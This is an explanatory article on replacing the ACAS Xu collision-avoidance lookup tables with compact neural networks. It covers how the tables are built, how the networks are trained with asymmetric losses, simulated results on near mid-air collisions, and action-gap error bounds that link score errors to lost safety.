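# Replacing decision tables with neural networks in safety-critical systems, and what the replacement may change

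## Decision tables and why they grow too large

A decision table stores a score for each action a machine could take in each situation it may meet. Engineers can compute the table long before the machine goes into service, so the onboard computer only has to look up the current situation and pick the action with the highest score. Some aircraft collision avoidance designs use such tables, but the largest don't fit in the memory of the computers that aviation authorities have approved for aircraft. Since 2016, researchers have tried to replace these tables with small neural networks trained to reproduce nearly the same scores. A network takes up far less memory, but it makes errors, which may or may not bring two aircraft too close together. Most of the published evidence on how to tell which errors matter concerns one system for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu.

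### From a decision problem to a table

Designers of such tables start from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. A state describes the current situation, including how far away the other aircraft is, in which direction, and how fast it is flying. In each state the system picks an action. The model then assigns a probability to every state that may follow, because pilots respond late and the other aircraft may turn. The designers also assign penalties to what they want to avoid, with a very large one for a collision and small ones for manoeuvres that may prove unnecessary. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything that matters from the past, such as the advice the aircraft is already following.

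Dynamic programming solves the model backwards. The calculation begins at the moment when the aircraft pass each other and the outcome is certain, and it steps back one moment at a time. At each step every action in every state receives a score, made up of its immediate reward (a cost with a minus sign) and the average of the best scores available afterwards, weighted by their probabilities:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

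Here $Q(s,a)$ is the score of action $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the immediate reward, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next.

This example of one such step uses invented numbers. Two aircraft will pass each other one moment from now, narrowly missing on their present courses. The penalty is 100 for a collision, 2 for a weak turn and 5 for a strong turn.

| Advisory | Cost of the manoeuvre | Chance of collision | Score |
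|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict (no manoeuvre) | 0 | 10% | 0 − 0.10 × 100 = −10 |
| Weak turn | 2 | 2% | −2 − 0.02 × 100 = −4 |
| Strong turn | 5 | 0% | −5 − 0 = −5 |

The weak turn has the highest score, so it becomes the advisory, the action that the system recommends in this state. The strong turn eliminates the risk of collision but scores one point lower because the designers gave it a larger penalty. A different penalty for turning would have produced a different table.

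The best score, −4, becomes the value of that state and is used to score the states one step earlier. One such state has the aircraft heading for a wide miss. If the system does nothing, there is a 10% chance of reaching the state above and a 90% chance of reaching a state with a value of zero, from which no harm can follow. Doing nothing therefore scores 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. A weak turn has an immediate penalty of 2, so it can't score better than −2, and the advisory is clear of conflict (COC). The calculation continues in this way through all the states, and each score takes account of the best that the system can do later.

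### The ACAS X family

Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) applies this method to real aircraft. It succeeds the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), whose logic is rule-based. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) distinguishes ACAS Xa, for large passenger and cargo aircraft, from ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu can also advise turns and passed a flight test on NASA's unmanned aircraft Ikhana in 2014.

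Of these two, regulators have so far permitted only ACAS Xa. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists it among the permitted systems in its circular *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), together with ACAS Xo, a set of optional features for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. The same circular describes systems with both vertical and horizontal manoeuvres as still in development. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed voluntary use of ACAS Xa in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024), but left out ACAS Xo because nobody had yet assessed it for European airspace. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported that the resulting European law, in force since 10 March 2025, accepts either ACAS Xa or the older version 7.1 logic. ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters,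 was still under development in January 2026, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026).

The system is permitted, but accounts of its use differ. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, noted that no manufacturer had yet obtained or even requested certification under the 2020 equipment standard for ACAS Xa. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, writes that ACAS X has been operational on commercial aircraft for years and that the versions on board use neural networks to compress the table. He cites no document for the claim about neural networks, and "for years" is hard to reconcile with Maggard's account.

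The official descriptions give little detail on whether the approved equipment runs on tables. Maggard mentions an "Optimized Resolution Logic" that replaces rules, but does not specify how a unit stores it. The engineering literature is more explicit. Julian and colleagues report that developers of an earlier version of ACAS Xa shrank its tables by exploiting the many states in which the available actions have identical scores, and that this was enough for purely vertical advice. The horizontal tables of ACAS Xu are much larger.

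### The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu

The horizontal logic describes an encounter between the aircraft that carries the system (the "ownship") and one other aircraft (the "intruder") by seven quantities:

| Symbol | State variable | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
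| v_own | Speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | seconds |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | degrees per second |

The first five determine the geometry as seen from above. The sixth, τ, adds the vertical dimension. If the aircraft will stay far apart in height for the next minute, a horizontal near miss matters less. The previous advisory is included so that the system doesn't switch from left to right and back without good reason.

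The five advisories are COC, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3 degrees per second. Even a strong turn takes half a minute to turn an aircraft by 90 degrees, so early advice helps a lot.

Six of the seven variables are continuous, so no table can hold an entry for every possible distance or angle. The designers therefore choose a limited set of values for each variable and store scores only for the combinations of these values, called grid points. A measured state almost never falls exactly on a grid point, so the system uses the scores of the nearest one. This rule is a convention added to the calculation, and it makes the borders between "turn" and "don't turn" run in steps on maps of the advisories.

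### How large the table is

Each variable added to a grid multiplies its size by the number of values used for that variable. Adding a speed with ten values makes the table ten times as large, and adding a second makes it a hundred times as large. The ACAS Xu grid has seven variables and 120 million points. With five scores at each point, the table holds 600 million numbers. At the usual four bytes per number, these occupy 2.4 GB, consistent with the "over 2GB" that Julian and colleagues report. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues), the first publication of the work, reports an uncompressed file size of 3.23 GB.

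This 2.4 GB table is already a reduced version. Dynamic programming originally produced hundreds of gigabytes (180 times 2.4 GB is 432 GB), and the engineers cut that by a factor of about 180 through downsampling. They removed grid points where the scores change smoothly, so that neighbouring points could stand in for the missing ones. Julian and colleagues judged the effect on decisions to be minor. The downsampled table then became the reference that the networks have to reproduce. A network that matched it perfectly would still differ from the original table wherever downsampling had changed a decision.

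Older avionics have no formal limit on how many numbers they can store, but Julian and colleagues consider a representation of less than 120 MB small enough. The reference table is twenty times that size. Storing each number in two bytes instead of four, which did not appreciably reduce ACAS Xa's performance, would only shrink the table to 1.2 GB.

Memory itself is inexpensive, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and costly, and a design that needs new hardware must bear that cost before it can fly. Newer certified computers have only partly helped. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest variants of one GE Aerospace flight management computer have 512 MB of working memory, and estimates that a system with the ACAS Xu table would need at least 4 GiB.

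Ordinary file compression doesn't help either, because it only saves disk space. The computer has to unpack the file before using it, and needs the whole table in working memory to follow several intruders at once. In the most demanding case Julian and colleagues consider, there are up to 30 intruders, and the computer has one second to evaluate hundreds of states before the next advisory is due. Using the symmetry between left and right turns also saves space, but Julian and colleagues found the saving too small at acceptable performance.

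### Why the scores are worth their space

The table is large because it stores a score for every advisory in each state. Storing only the winning advisory would take three bits per state, enough to distinguish five advisories, or about 45 MB for all 120 million grid points. That would fit the target comfortably, but the system keeps the scores because it uses them in flight for more than picking the highest.

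One use comes from imperfect sensors. The system doesn't know exactly where the intruder is. A filtering method (an unscented Kalman filter) turns the noisy measurements into a handful of possible states, each with a weight for how likely it is, and the computer averages the scores over them:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)},a)$$

where $b(s^{(i)})$ is the weight of the $i$-th possible state and $a^*$ is the advisory with the best average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the intruder is in a harmless position with weight 0.7 and in a dangerous one with weight 0.3. In the harmless position COC scores 0 and a weak left turn −1; in the dangerous one COC scores −10 and the turn −2. A vote among the winners would give COC, by 0.7 to 0.3. The averages are −3 for COC and −1.3 for the turn, so the system advises the turn. The scores record how bad a mistake would be, and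 a list of winners has lost that information.

Handling several intruders at once would also enlarge the table. It covers encounters with one intruder, and adding a second would require more variables, which would multiply its size again. ACAS Xu instead looks up the five scores for each intruder separately and combines them, either by going by the worst-case intruder or by adding the scores and choosing the advisory with the best total. A turn that is second best against each of two aircraft may be the best choice when both are present.

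Designers also use the scores to tune the finished system. They apply what Julian and colleagues call online costs, fixed corrections that the computer makes to the scores during flight. One of these lowers the scores of COC and of weak turns after a strong turn, so that the system does not end a strong alert too early and have to alert again. Whether such a correction changes the advisory depends on how far apart the scores were. A copy of the table that ranks the advisories correctly but distorts the differences between their scores can therefore respond differently from the original to the same correction, sensor noise or pair of intruders.

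### A network in place of stored numbers

A neural network replaces the stored numbers with a formula that computes them on demand. For ACAS Xu, the formula takes the seven state variables as inputs and returns five scores, with several layers of simple units in between. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the ReLU, the layers would reduce to a single linear formula. That would be useless here, because when Julian and colleagues fitted a linear formula, its typical error was about as large as the spread of the scores. With the ReLU, the network's output consists of many flat pieces joined at their edges, and training adjusts the weights until the pieces lie close to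 the scores in the table. Only the weights need to be stored. The first network for ACAS Xu had about 600,000 of them, a thousandth of the table's 600 million numbers. This reduction is possible because neighbouring states tend to have similar scores. The network's output also changes without jumps between states, so it gives a score for any state without using the nearest grid point.

Much of the research on such networks uses simplified models instead of the real systems. HCAS and VCAS, the horizontal and vertical collision avoidance systems, are open-source models inspired by early prototypes of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa, and anyone can download their tables and repeat an experiment. HCAS has the same five advisories as ACAS Xu but fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), whereas the standards for the real systems allow for ground speeds up to 600 knots. That leaves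 distance and two angles as continuous inputs. HCAS has 40 sub-tables, one for each combination of eight values of τ and five previous advisories, and each has 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 grid points. Christensen and colleagues describe τ in HCAS as the time to the closest point of approach, although in the ACAS Xu table it means the time until vertical separation is lost.

VCAS works with the height difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. It has nine advisories, which range from COC through "do not climb" and "do not descend" to instructions to climb or descend at a stated minimum rate. Each of its nine sub-tables, one per previous advisory, has 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 grid points. Multiplying out gives these totals:

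| System | Grid points | Advisories | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, horizontal | 120 million | 5 | 600 million |
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 5 | 10.8 million |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 9 | 328 million |

HCAS is small enough for a desktop computer to check a network at every grid point. This makes it convenient for research, but it also limits what a good result on HCAS can prove about ACAS Xu. A certified product differs from HCAS even more in scale. According to Christensen and colleagues, the state spaces in the full specifications of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu are up to four orders of magnitude larger than those of the HCAS and VCAS tables.

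## Training a network to reproduce the table

A new network begins with random weights, so its first scores are meaningless. Training improves the weights in many small steps. At each step, the computer runs the network on a batch of grid points and compares its scores with those in the reference table. A loss function combines the errors into a single number. The computer then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect this number, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. To train the first ACAS Xu network, in 2016, Julian and colleagues used batches of 65,536 grid points and went through the whole table 1,200 times. This took about 2.2 million steps and four days on four graphics processors.

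Julian and colleagues trained and evaluated their network on the same 120 million grid points. Engineers usually hold back some data to test a network on cases outside its training, but Julian and colleagues didn't need to because the network only has to reproduce a table, and they already had every entry. Their evaluation leaves out the states between the grid points, where nearly every real encounter lies.

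### Why small errors can change the advisory

The usual loss function is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the network's scores and the table's. It penalizes errors of the same size equally, whichever advisory the score belongs to and whether the score is too high or too low. The next table uses invented scores to show what can go wrong in one state. Networks A and B each have two errors of 0.6.

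| | Reference table | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Weak left | −4 | −4.6 | −3.4 |
| Weak right | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Strong left | −5 | −4.4 | −5.6 |
| Strong right | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Advisory | weak left | strong left | weak left |
| Sum of squared errors | | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The two networks have the same squared error, but network A gives a different advisory from the table's. The action gap, which is the distance between the table's best and second-best scores, is only one point here, so two errors of just over half a point in opposite directions are enough to swap them. Julian and colleagues found that the action gap is small in many states of the real table. A network can therefore have small errors everywhere and still give different advice from the table in many states.

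Another option is to train the network as a classifier that only picks the winning advisory. The standard loss, categorical cross-entropy, preserves the advisories well, but the training doesn't use the other scores. In the state above, the target would be "weak left" whether COC scored −10 or −4.1. ACAS Xu needs the other scores when it averages over uncertain positions or combines several intruders, so Julian and colleagues rejected this option. Christensen and colleagues later used it, however, for HCAS and VCAS, which need only the winning advisory.

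### The asymmetric loss

The 2016 solution multiplies the squared error wherever an error could change the advisory, which happens when the network scores the best advisory too low or another too high. Errors in the opposite directions only widen the best advisory's lead, so they keep the ordinary penalty. The 2016 and 2018 papers show the multipliers only as curves on a graph. They report that the multiplier for the best advisory is four times the multiplier for the others, because each state has one best advisory and four others.

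Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, printed a full formula for the HCAS and VCAS networks. With $e$ for the network's score minus the table's, and $N$ for the number of advisories, it is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} e^2 & \text{best advisory too high, or another too low} \\ c\,(e^2 + |e|) & \text{another advisory too high} \\ c\,(N-1)(e^2 + |e|) & \text{best advisory too low} \end{cases}$$

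With $c$ set to 40 and five advisories, the multipliers are 40 and 160. The added term $|e|$ matters for small errors. When $|e|$ is 0.01, its square is only 0.0001, too little to drive further correction.

In the invented state, the formula gives Network A a much larger loss than Network B. Network A scores weak left too low, which adds 160 × (0.36 + 0.6) = 153.6, and strong left too high, which adds 40 × 0.96 = 38.4, for a total of 192. Network B scores weak left too high and strong left too low, and each error adds 0.36, for a total of 0.72. Training will therefore correct errors like A's long before errors like B's.

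However, the formula measures the error in each score separately and does not account for their order. If a network put all five scores two points too low, the advisory would stay the same, but the loss would be 160 × (4 + 2) + 4 × 4 = 976, five times the loss for network A.

A network trained on the ACAS Xu table with plain squared error reproduced each of the four turning advisories in only 72–74% of the states where the table gave it. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by using the asymmetric loss.

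### The single large network

Julian and colleagues first fixed the network's size so that it would take up only a few megabytes. They then compared networks with three to seven hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and settled on six, with wide layers at the start and narrower ones towards the end. More layers brought little improvement.

The trained network takes up 2.4 MB. According to the 2018 paper, its root mean squared error, in the same units as the scores, is 0.923, about a twentieth of the spread of the scores in the table. The network gives a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of the 120 million grid points, or about 2.4 million states. Decision trees of up to 100 MB changed the advisory at more than 6% of the points.

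The overall figure looks better than the results for turning advisories, of which the network failed to reproduce 6–10%. The two figures are compatible because most of the table is COC, which is easy to reproduce. If both figures describe the same network, turning advisories can make up at most about a third of the grid points.

The 2016 paper also compared how the network and the table rank the advisories below the best one. It gives a slightly different error rate for the best advisory, 2.07%. The top two advisories, in order, differed from the table's in 23.83% of states, and the order of all five differed in 37.94%. The network therefore gives the right advisory but ranks the wrong one second in about a fifth of all states. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, which does little to keep the lower-ranked advisories in order. The second-ranked advisory has no effect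 when there is a single intruder in a known position, but it can matter when the computer adds up the scores for two intruders.

To test how these differences affect flight, Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million aircraft encounters with sensor noise, weighting each by its likelihood. They counted near mid-air collisions (NMACs), which Julian and Kochenderfer define as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also counted alerts and reversals, where the system changes the direction of its advice. For comparison, they ran several versions of the table made with "origami" compression, which merges parts of the table that are alike within a set tolerance, including mirror images.

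| Version | Size | Best advisory changed | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference table | 2.4 GB | – | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, tolerance 0.0003 | 813 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, tolerance 0.003 | 447 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 | 65.3% | 0.68% |
| Origami, tolerance 0.03 | 173 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 | 62.6% | 1.18% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% |

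The network had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table, and fewer alerts and reversals. None of the origami versions met the 120 MB target. The most exact one behaved almost like the original. The version with a tolerance of 0.003 changed nearly 6% of the advisories and still had fewer NMACs than the table, but it alerted in ten more encounters per hundred. The share of changed advisories is therefore a poor guide to the number of NMACs.

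Julian and colleagues caution that the encounters they tested concentrate on near misses, and that a network that alerts earlier might give more unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic. They call for tests on a wider range of encounters before anyone relies on the lower alert rate.

### From one network to 45

The large network was far too slow. A table lookup fetches five stored numbers, while the network uses all 600,000 of its weights for every state. The 2018 paper reports that the network took 50 times as long, averaging 0.6 milliseconds per state on a modern computer. At that speed, 500 states would take 0.3 seconds, but approved aircraft computers are slower and must also run other tasks before the next advisory is due.

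Julian and colleagues first tried pruning, which removes the connections with the smallest weights, 2% at a time, and retrains the rest. Other researchers had removed 90% of the connections in image-recognition networks without harm. In this network, both the score error and the share of changed advisories had doubled by the time 60% of the connections were gone, and the changes were scattered over the whole state space. A pruned network also needs extra bookkeeping, so the gain in speed would have been small.

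Julian and colleagues then divided the table by two of its seven state variables, the time τ until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory, which together have 45 combinations of values in the table. They trained a separate network for each combination, with the remaining five variables as inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 weights. The computer runs only the network that fits the current τ and previous advisory, which takes about a fiftieth of the computation the large network needs. The 45 networks together use no more memory than the large one. Each takes about two hours to train, and four graphics processors can train them all in a day.

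This removed the slowdown, and the array ran 3% faster than the table lookup. But a network trained for one value of τ can't use the table's entries for neighbouring values.

### Removing a penalty from the training data

The small networks performed worse than expected in simulation. The first simulations had revealed many split advisories, in which the system announces COC in the middle of an encounter and then has to alert again. The designers had since corrected the reference table to reduce them, and Julian and colleagues trained all later networks on the updated version.

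They traced part of the problem to a penalty on COC. The table applies it when an alert is already in progress and the two aircraft, if both flew straight on, would pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty keeps the system from ending an alert too early. With the intruder at $x = \rho\cos\theta$ ahead and $y = \rho\sin\theta$ to the side, and its velocity relative to the ownship written as

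$$d_x = v_{int}\cos\psi - v_{own}, \qquad d_y = v_{int}\sin\psi,$$

the time to the closest point and the distance there are

$$t = -\frac{x\,d_x + y\,d_y}{d_x^2 + d_y^2}, \qquad d = \sqrt{(x + t\,d_x)^2 + (y + t\,d_y)^2}.$$

For an intruder coming the other way on a parallel track, $d$ is the sideways distance between the tracks. COC receives the penalty at 3,990 feet but not at 4,010 feet. When the intruder is far away, the score of COC is about zero at 4,010 feet and −15 or lower at 3,990 feet.

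Most penalties in the table have no such sharp edge, because dynamic programming passes part of each one back to the states that lead up to it. This penalty is not passed back, because if the system chooses COC, the previous advisory in the next state is COC and the penalty no longer applies.

A ReLU network's output is continuous, so it can only approximate the edge with a very steep slope, which uses up units needed elsewhere. Because the same weights are used for every state, the poor fit at the edge also caused errors far from it.

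Julian and colleagues therefore subtracted the penalty from the scores before training. In flight, the computer works out $d$ from the formula and applies the penalty to the network's output. The sharp edge is then exact, and the network only has to fit the smoother remainder. Its errors fell throughout the plotted area, including at close range, where the original scores had no such edge.

### Training with the run-time costs

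There were still too many reversals because of the online costs, the corrections that the computer makes to the scores during flight. Adding them to the table enlarged the area of strong alerts around the ownship, as the designers intended, but adding them to the network's scores changed its advisories much less.

To see why, suppose that in the invented state above, the previous advisory was a strong left turn and an online cost of 1.5 lowers the scores of COC and both weak turns.

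| | Weak left, after the cost | Strong left | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference table | −4 − 1.5 = −5.5 | −5 | strong left |
| Network B | −3.4 − 1.5 = −4.9 | −5.6 | weak left |

The asymmetric loss favoured Network B, even though Network B's kind of error makes a network hard to tune. It kept the advisory by widening the action gap from 1 point to 2.2, so a correction of 1.5 no longer closes the gap.

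To fix this, Julian and colleagues added the online costs to the table before choosing the "best" advisory for the loss function, but left the scores to be reproduced unchanged. In the example, strong left replaces weak left as the best advisory, and the two networks' losses swap, so A's loss is now 0.72 and B's is 192. After the online cost is added, A scores weak left at −6.1 and strong left at −4.4, so it picks strong left, as the table does.

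This ties the network to one set of costs. Without those costs, network A would advise a strong left turn where the table alone advises a weak one. If designers adjust the costs later, they can no longer assume that the network will follow the table, and may have to retrain it.

Julian and colleagues tested each stage on 10 million simulated encounters:

| Version | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
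|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, before the repairs | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| Penalty removed from training | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Online costs also used in training | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

Before the repairs, the networks led to 25% more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table. Removing the penalty from the training data cut the excess to 6%, and training with the online costs eliminated it. The final version leads to 1.4% fewer NMACs than the table, a difference so small that it may be due to chance. It also produces fewer alerts and split advisories. Reversals remain about a sixth more frequent than with the table, which the paper calls a slight increase.

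Each repair brought the networks' results closer to the decision table's in every column, even where this made them worse. For instance, the unrepaired networks had the fewest split advisories, but also the fewest alerts that could be split. These figures are not comparable with those of 2016 because both the reference table and the set of encounters had changed.

Julian and colleagues also tested the networks with several intruders at once, in a single example with ten aircraft. All ten followed the networks' advice for 80 seconds, and no two came closer than 5,564 feet, though a few had to reverse their turns. One favourable example isn't enough to tell whether the disorder among the lower-ranked scores causes harm in such encounters.

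### Can a copy be better than the original?

Julian and colleagues argue in both papers that a network can outperform the table it was trained on because it interpolates better. The network's smooth border between COC and a turn may lie some way outside the table's stepped border, which would make the alert come earlier.

Both papers support this with individual encounters. In the 2016 paper's encounter, the table and the network both advise a left turn, but the network advises it sooner. The aircraft following the table can't get clear, reverses its turn too late and has a near mid-air collision (NMAC), while the aircraft following the network passes in front of the intruder. In one encounter from the 2018 paper, the network alerts seven seconds before the table, and in another it turns the aircraft in the opposite direction from the table. In both, the aircraft has an NMAC when it follows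 the table but not when it follows the network.

The explanation is plausible, particularly because the reference table had already lost many grid points where the scores change smoothly. A smooth curve through the remaining points may come closer to the missing values than the nearest neighbour does. But the simulations don't isolate this effect. The 45 unrepaired networks were just as smooth as the final ones and had a quarter more NMACs than the table, so smoothness alone doesn't make a network safer. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would compare the network with a table that uses a better rule for the states between grid points, such as a weighted average of the surrounding entries.

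### Later networks of the same kind

Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to the open-source systems in 2019. Their 40 networks for HCAS take up 442 KB instead of 40.6 MB and give the table's advisory 97.9% of the time. For VCAS, nine networks take up 103 KB instead of 1.22 GB and agree with the table 94.9% of the time. However, the VCAS networks have no input for the intruder's vertical speed and only deal with intruders in level flight. The table has 39 values for that speed, so the networks replace only about 31 MB of it, and the real saving is a factor of about 300 instead of 12,000.

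Most later research on ACAS Xu uses a set of 45 published networks with hidden layers of 50 units, slightly larger than those in the 2018 paper. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these networks with a set of ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the table gives COC, but in only 57–70% of states where it gives a turn, below the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported for their single large network.

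The low figures may be due more to the tables than to the training. The five tables that Boniol and colleagues used have nearly 90 million states each, or about 450 million in all, whereas the reference table of 2018 had 120 million. The five tables also have ten values of τ, one more than the networks cover. The networks were therefore probably trained on a different version of the logic. The paper also does not make clear whether each network was tested only at the value of τ for which it was trained. If the networks were tested at other values too, many of the disagreements would come from using them outside their range.

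## From score errors to changed advisories and lost safety

Engineers can compare a network with its reference table in three ways. The score error is the difference between the network's score and the table's score for one action in one state. Advisory agreement is the share of states in which both pick the same action. Loss of performance is how much worse aircraft do over whole encounters when they follow the network instead of the table, measured in score or in additional near mid-air collisions (NMACs). Score errors and agreement are easy to measure at every grid point, but safety depends on the loss of performance. Small score errors don't guarantee high agreement, and high agreement doesn't guarantee a small loss.

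### When an error can change the advisory

Whether an error can change the advisory depends on the action gap, the distance between the table's best and second-best scores. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the table's score for action $a$ in state $s$ and $\hat Q(s,a)$ the network's, and suppose that none of the network's scores in this state is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. The network then scores the table's advisory $a^*$ at no less than $Q(s,a^*) - \varepsilon$, and any other advisory $a$ at no more than $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon$. Subtracting gives

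$$\hat Q(s,a^*) - \hat Q(s,a) \;\ge\; Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a) - 2\varepsilon \;\ge\; g(s) - 2\varepsilon,$$

where $g(s)$ is the action gap. If the gap is larger than $2\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is positive and the advisory stays the same.

Take a state in which the two best scores are 4.0 and 3.5, so that the gap is 0.5. In the worst case the network scores the best advisory too low and its rival too high, each by the full error:

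| | Reference table | Worst case, error 0.2 | Worst case, error 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best advisory | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Second-best advisory | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Network's choice | | unchanged | changed |

If two advisories' scores differ by 0.5, the network would produce a tie by scoring the higher one 0.25 too low and the lower one 0.25 too high. Larger errors can change their order but won't always. For example, if the network scores both advisories 0.3 too high, their order stays the same.

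*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026), a mathematical analysis of how learning programs converge, relies on the same limit. An error in the scores can change the chosen action only in states whose gap is at most twice the error. Engineers can count these states in the table before training a network. If 10% of the states have a gap of 0.5 or less, a network whose errors never exceed 0.25 must agree with the table in at least the other 90%.

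The same argument applies when the computer averages the scores over several possible positions of the intruder. If the weights are positive and add up to one, the error of the average is still at most $\varepsilon$, so the gap between the averages still has to exceed $2\varepsilon$. When the computer adds up the scores for several intruders, their errors can add up too. The gap between the totals then has to exceed $4\varepsilon$ for two intruders and $20\varepsilon$ for ten, so a network can be accurate enough for one intruder but not for ten.

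### What one changed advisory costs

The same inequality limits the damage from a single change. If the network picks $\hat a$ instead of $a^*$, it must have scored $\hat a$ at least as high, so

$$Q(s,\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(s,\hat a) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat Q(s,a^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; Q(s,a^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The wrong advisory's score in the table is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the right one's. In the example with an error of 0.3, it is 0.5 points worse, which is below the limit of 0.6. This difference is the loss from one wrong advisory if the aircraft follows the table from the next second on, because each score assumes the best possible choices afterwards.

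Advisory agreement doesn't measure how much score is lost when the network chooses a different advisory from the table. In the invented state used to explain dynamic programming, a weak turn scored −4, a strong turn −5 and clear of conflict (COC) −10. A network loses one point if it advises the strong turn and six if it advises COC, but either counts as one disagreement.

Score errors often cause wrong choices where the gap between the two best scores is small, but those choices lose little. A wrong choice loses much more where the gap is large, but the errors are rarely large enough to cause one. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes this trade-off, and Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to explain why learning programs often perform almost as well as possible with scores that are still far from correct. Suppose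 that halving the largest error also halves the number of states in which the advisory can change. Since it also halves the most that each change can lose, the upper limit on the average loss per decision falls to a quarter.

Julian and colleagues found small gaps between scores in many states of the ACAS Xu table. These gaps make high agreement with the table hard to achieve, but they also mean that many of the disagreements lose little in score. This holds only if the network's errors are small everywhere. A network whose scores are off by four points in the state above can advise COC and lose the full six points.

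### The loss over a whole encounter

An encounter consists of many decisions, and each wrong one affects the states that follow. To add up the losses, imagine that the network controls the aircraft for the first few seconds and the table takes over for the rest. Handing over one second later adds one decision by the network, and the cost of that decision is the difference between two scores in the table. Summing over all $T$ decisions gives the whole loss:

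$$J_{\text{table}} - J_{\text{network}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_t(s_t,a^*_t) - Q_t(s_t,\hat a_t)\,\big] \;\le\; 2T\varepsilon$$

$J$ is the average total score of an encounter, and $s_t$ is the state that the aircraft reaches after $t-1$ decisions by the network. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) splits the loss in this way. The loss is at most $2T\varepsilon$ because none of the $T$ differences exceeds $2\varepsilon$.

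The better-known version is for tasks without a fixed end. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, wanted to know whether small errors could lead to arbitrarily bad performance once a program replaces its table with an approximation. They used a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that makes each later reward count a little less. Their proof looks at the state with the largest loss $L$. The first decision there loses at most $2\varepsilon$, and everything afterwards loses at most $L$ again, reduced by the discount:

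$$L \le 2\varepsilon + \gamma L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The loss is bounded, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it can be 200 times the error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses a closely related formula for programs that store one value per state instead of one per action. It gives 198% as the largest loss from an error of 1%, and calls the bound pessimistic but finite. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) connects the two versions by proving that, over a limited number of steps, the loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ times the sum of the discounts. Without discounting, that sum is the number of steps.

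### Why the bound is of little use for ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu issues an advisory every second, so a one-minute encounter has 60 decisions. If no error of the single large network exceeded its root-mean-square error of 0.923, the bound on the loss would be 2 × 60 × 0.923 = 111 points. This is about six times the standard deviation of the scores in the table, which is about 18.

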